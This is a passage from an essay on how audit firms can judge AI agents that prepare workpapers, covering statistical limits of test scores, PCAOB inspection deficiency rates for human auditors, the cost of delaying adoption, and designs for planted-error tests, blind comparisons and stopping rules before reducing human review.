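Running an agent eight times on each of 45 workpapers does not produce 360 independent cases, because an agent that fails a workpaper once is likely to fail it again. The 45 workpapers also come from only six companies. If the agent tended to get either everything right or everything wrong at each company, a perfect score would amount to six successes in a row, and the failure rate could be as high as 39%. The actual upper limit on the failure rate is between 6% and 39%, depending on how similar the results are within each company. A firm collecting its own evidence should therefore count clients as well as workpapers, since 300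 clean workpapers from 100 clients are much better evidence than 300 from five.

Picking the top model from a ranking adds another bias, because part of its lead may be luck. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Claude Fable 5.1 by just over three percentage points on those 45 workpapers. A firm that chooses a model this way should test it again on new cases and use the second score.

### What weak and strong scores support

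A weak score is good evidence that an agent's work needs review. Tumpati and colleagues argue that a model that cannot reconcile clean, complete documents is unlikely to be reliable on real ones, which are messier. But a model that handles clean documents well may still fail on messy ones.

An agent with a weak score may still be useful as an assistant. Only 7.58% of the agents' revenue workpapers passed every check, but the workpapers met about 78% of the checks on average. An auditor who starts from such a draft may finish sooner than one who starts from a blank template, as long as the mistakes are easy to find. If they are hard to find, the auditor may have to redo the whole test, and the draft then saves no time. A firm can check whether the drafts help by timing a few auditors with and without them and comparing the errors in their finished work.

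A strong score is evidence of how well an agent handles cases like those in the test, but the most serious failures may occur in other kinds of cases. An agent could be right about 99% of workpapers at honest companies and still accept every forged shipping record at a dishonest one. Whatever the score, the engagement partner still has a duty to review the evidence.

But the level of review should vary with the score. If a firm's own tests confirm the agents' 94.51% pass rate on the completeness of journal entries, a senior auditor who rechecks every such workpaper is using hours that could go to auditing revenue.

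### Human audits fail too

Firms that want to adopt AI faster can point to the record of human auditors. In August 2026, the PCAOB published its latest inspection reports on the six largest American firms. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits in which the firm had signed without sufficient appropriate evidence:

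| Firm | Audits inspected in 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 64 | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 64 | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 64 | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 64 | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 27 | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 29 | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The combined rate for 2025 was 8% at the four largest firms and 13% at all six. Smaller firms tend to do worse. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) estimates the 2024 rate at 39% for all inspected firms, and at 61% for firms that are outside the global networks and that the PCAOB inspects only every three years. In a separate programme for broker audits, inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

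These figures do not measure how often audits fail in general, because inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), inspectors reviewed 64 EY audits, choosing 48 for their risk, 12 at random and 4 for a team that studies particular topics. All three deficient audits were in the risk-based group. None of the random audits was deficient, but the sample is so small that the true deficiency rate across EY's audits could still be as high as 22%. Inspectors also read only part of each file, so they may miss deficiencies.

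A deficiency means that the audit had not provided reasonable assurance when the firm signed the opinion. It does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms led a company to correct its accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). The centre speaks for the audit profession and has an interest in making this point. The figure is only partly reassuring, because inspectors see the auditor's file but not the company's books, and usually cannot tell whether the accounts contain a material misstatement.

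The 8% of deficient audits can't fairly be compared with the 31% of workpapers that Claude Opus 5.5 failed, because the PCAOB examined finished audits that had been through several layers of human review, while the agent's workpapers were first drafts. A fair comparison would compare the agent's drafts with trainees' drafts, or audits that used agents with audits that did not.

The human benchmark also varies a lot from year to year. The rate at the four largest firms was 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. According to an article on CLS Blue Sky Blog, the odds that chance explains the latest fall, from 20% to 8%, are 1 in 14,000. Its author suspects that inspections have become more lenient since the SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, but admits this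 is speculation.

EY instead credits its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including wider use of AI, according to *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (TheCorporateCounsel.net, 2026). If EY is right, firms that delay adopting AI are missing out on better audits. But PCAOB staff attributed the large firms' improvement the year before to more in-person work, better training, more central resources and closer supervision. EY increased its spending on people and technology together, so its results cannot show how much AI contributed.

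### The cost of waiting

The harm from delaying an AI agent and the harm from adopting one too early both depend on how many errors reviewers catch. In the earlier example, staff without AI leave faults in 10% of workpapers and an agent makes errors in 31%. A firm that prepares 10,000 workpapers a year would have about 380 fewer faulty ones with the agent if its reviewers caught 80% of the errors, but about 550 more if they caught only half. A firm that does not know its reviewers' catch rate cannot tell whether a year's delay would forgo an improvement or prevent additional faults, and measuring the rate would take far less effort than dealing with the results of a wrong guess.

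Delay also means forgoing time savings. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, says that one client, the accounting firm UHY, cut the time spent on engagements by 20% to 30%. The figure comes from Fieldguide's own case study, which gives no error rate. If the figure is roughly right, a firm could charge less or spend the saved hours on difficult judgements, but only the second would directly benefit investors.

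If every firm waits for better evidence, it may take a long time to arrive, because it has to come from audits. This is the strongest objection to waiting, but it applies to firms that do nothing in the meantime. A firm can collect the evidence without putting investors at risk by running an AI agent alongside its normal procedures, so the objection gives much less support to removing existing checks now.

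### Evidence for lighter review

The PCAOB's rules already leave room for lighter review, since a firm may replace some ordinary supervision if it can show that the substitute achieves the same objective. One way to gather that evidence is to plant known errors in copies of old audit files. The firm could add false sales, change dates and remove documents in some copies, and leave others unchanged to count false alarms. Someone who knows how the agent works should design a few of the errors to get past it. Benchek and colleagues kept a register of every contradiction they planted in their invented companies. A firm would also need a register of its planted errors to score the results.

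The firm can test its reviewers in the same way. Suppose they catch 34 of 40 planted faults (85%). With so few faults, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 71% to 93%. In the earlier example, reviewers had to catch at least 68% for the agent to be no worse than staff, so even the low end of this range would be enough. If they caught 17 of 20, the rate would still be 85%, but the range would start at 64%, below the required 68%, and the firm could not rule out that the agent was making its audits worse.

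Planted errors show only whether people and agents find the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. To test ordinary work, a firm can run a blind comparison in which staff and the agent complete workpapers from the same files. Senior auditors would grade the workpapers against one rubric without knowing who prepared which. The firm would first have to copy them all into the same format, because graders could recognize the agent's sentence fragments and odd cell layouts. The firm should use the staff who would normally do the job, with their usual tools, and record how long the corrections take.

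The comparison would need about 690 workpapers from each side, more than most firms would expect, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 10% and a 15% error rate. Having both sides complete the same workpapers would usually reduce that number, but a small firm would probably still have to pool its results with other firms' or rely on a vendor's trial. In a vendor's trial, it should ask to see the failed cases as well as the average result.

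The firm also needs a stopping rule, which sets in advance how many cases to check and what result will justify lighter review. Otherwise, the firm may keep checking until the record happens to look good. Suppose a firm wants 60 clean workpapers in a row as evidence that the failure rate is below 5%. An agent that fails exactly 5% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing the first 60. But if the firm restarts the count after every failure, the same agent has about a 78% chance of producing a clean run of 60 within its first 600 workpapers.

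A sensible rule would cover one area of the audit at a time. For accounts payable, the firm might require 300 clean workpapers from at least 100 clients before its reviewers switch from checking every workpaper to checking a random one in five. If they found one serious missed error, they would go back to checking every workpaper. The count would restart with each new version of the model.

The firm should base its one-in-five checking rate on what could go wrong before anyone noticed. If the agent began to get 5% of workpapers wrong and reviewers caught 80% of the faulty ones they checked, the firm would complete 125 workpapers on average, about six of them faulty, before a reviewer found the first fault. It could then go back and recheck the others. Six faulty workpapers may be acceptable for routine supplier invoices, but for year-end revenue they could mean six wrong audit opinions, so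 the firm should keep checking every year-end revenue workpaper.
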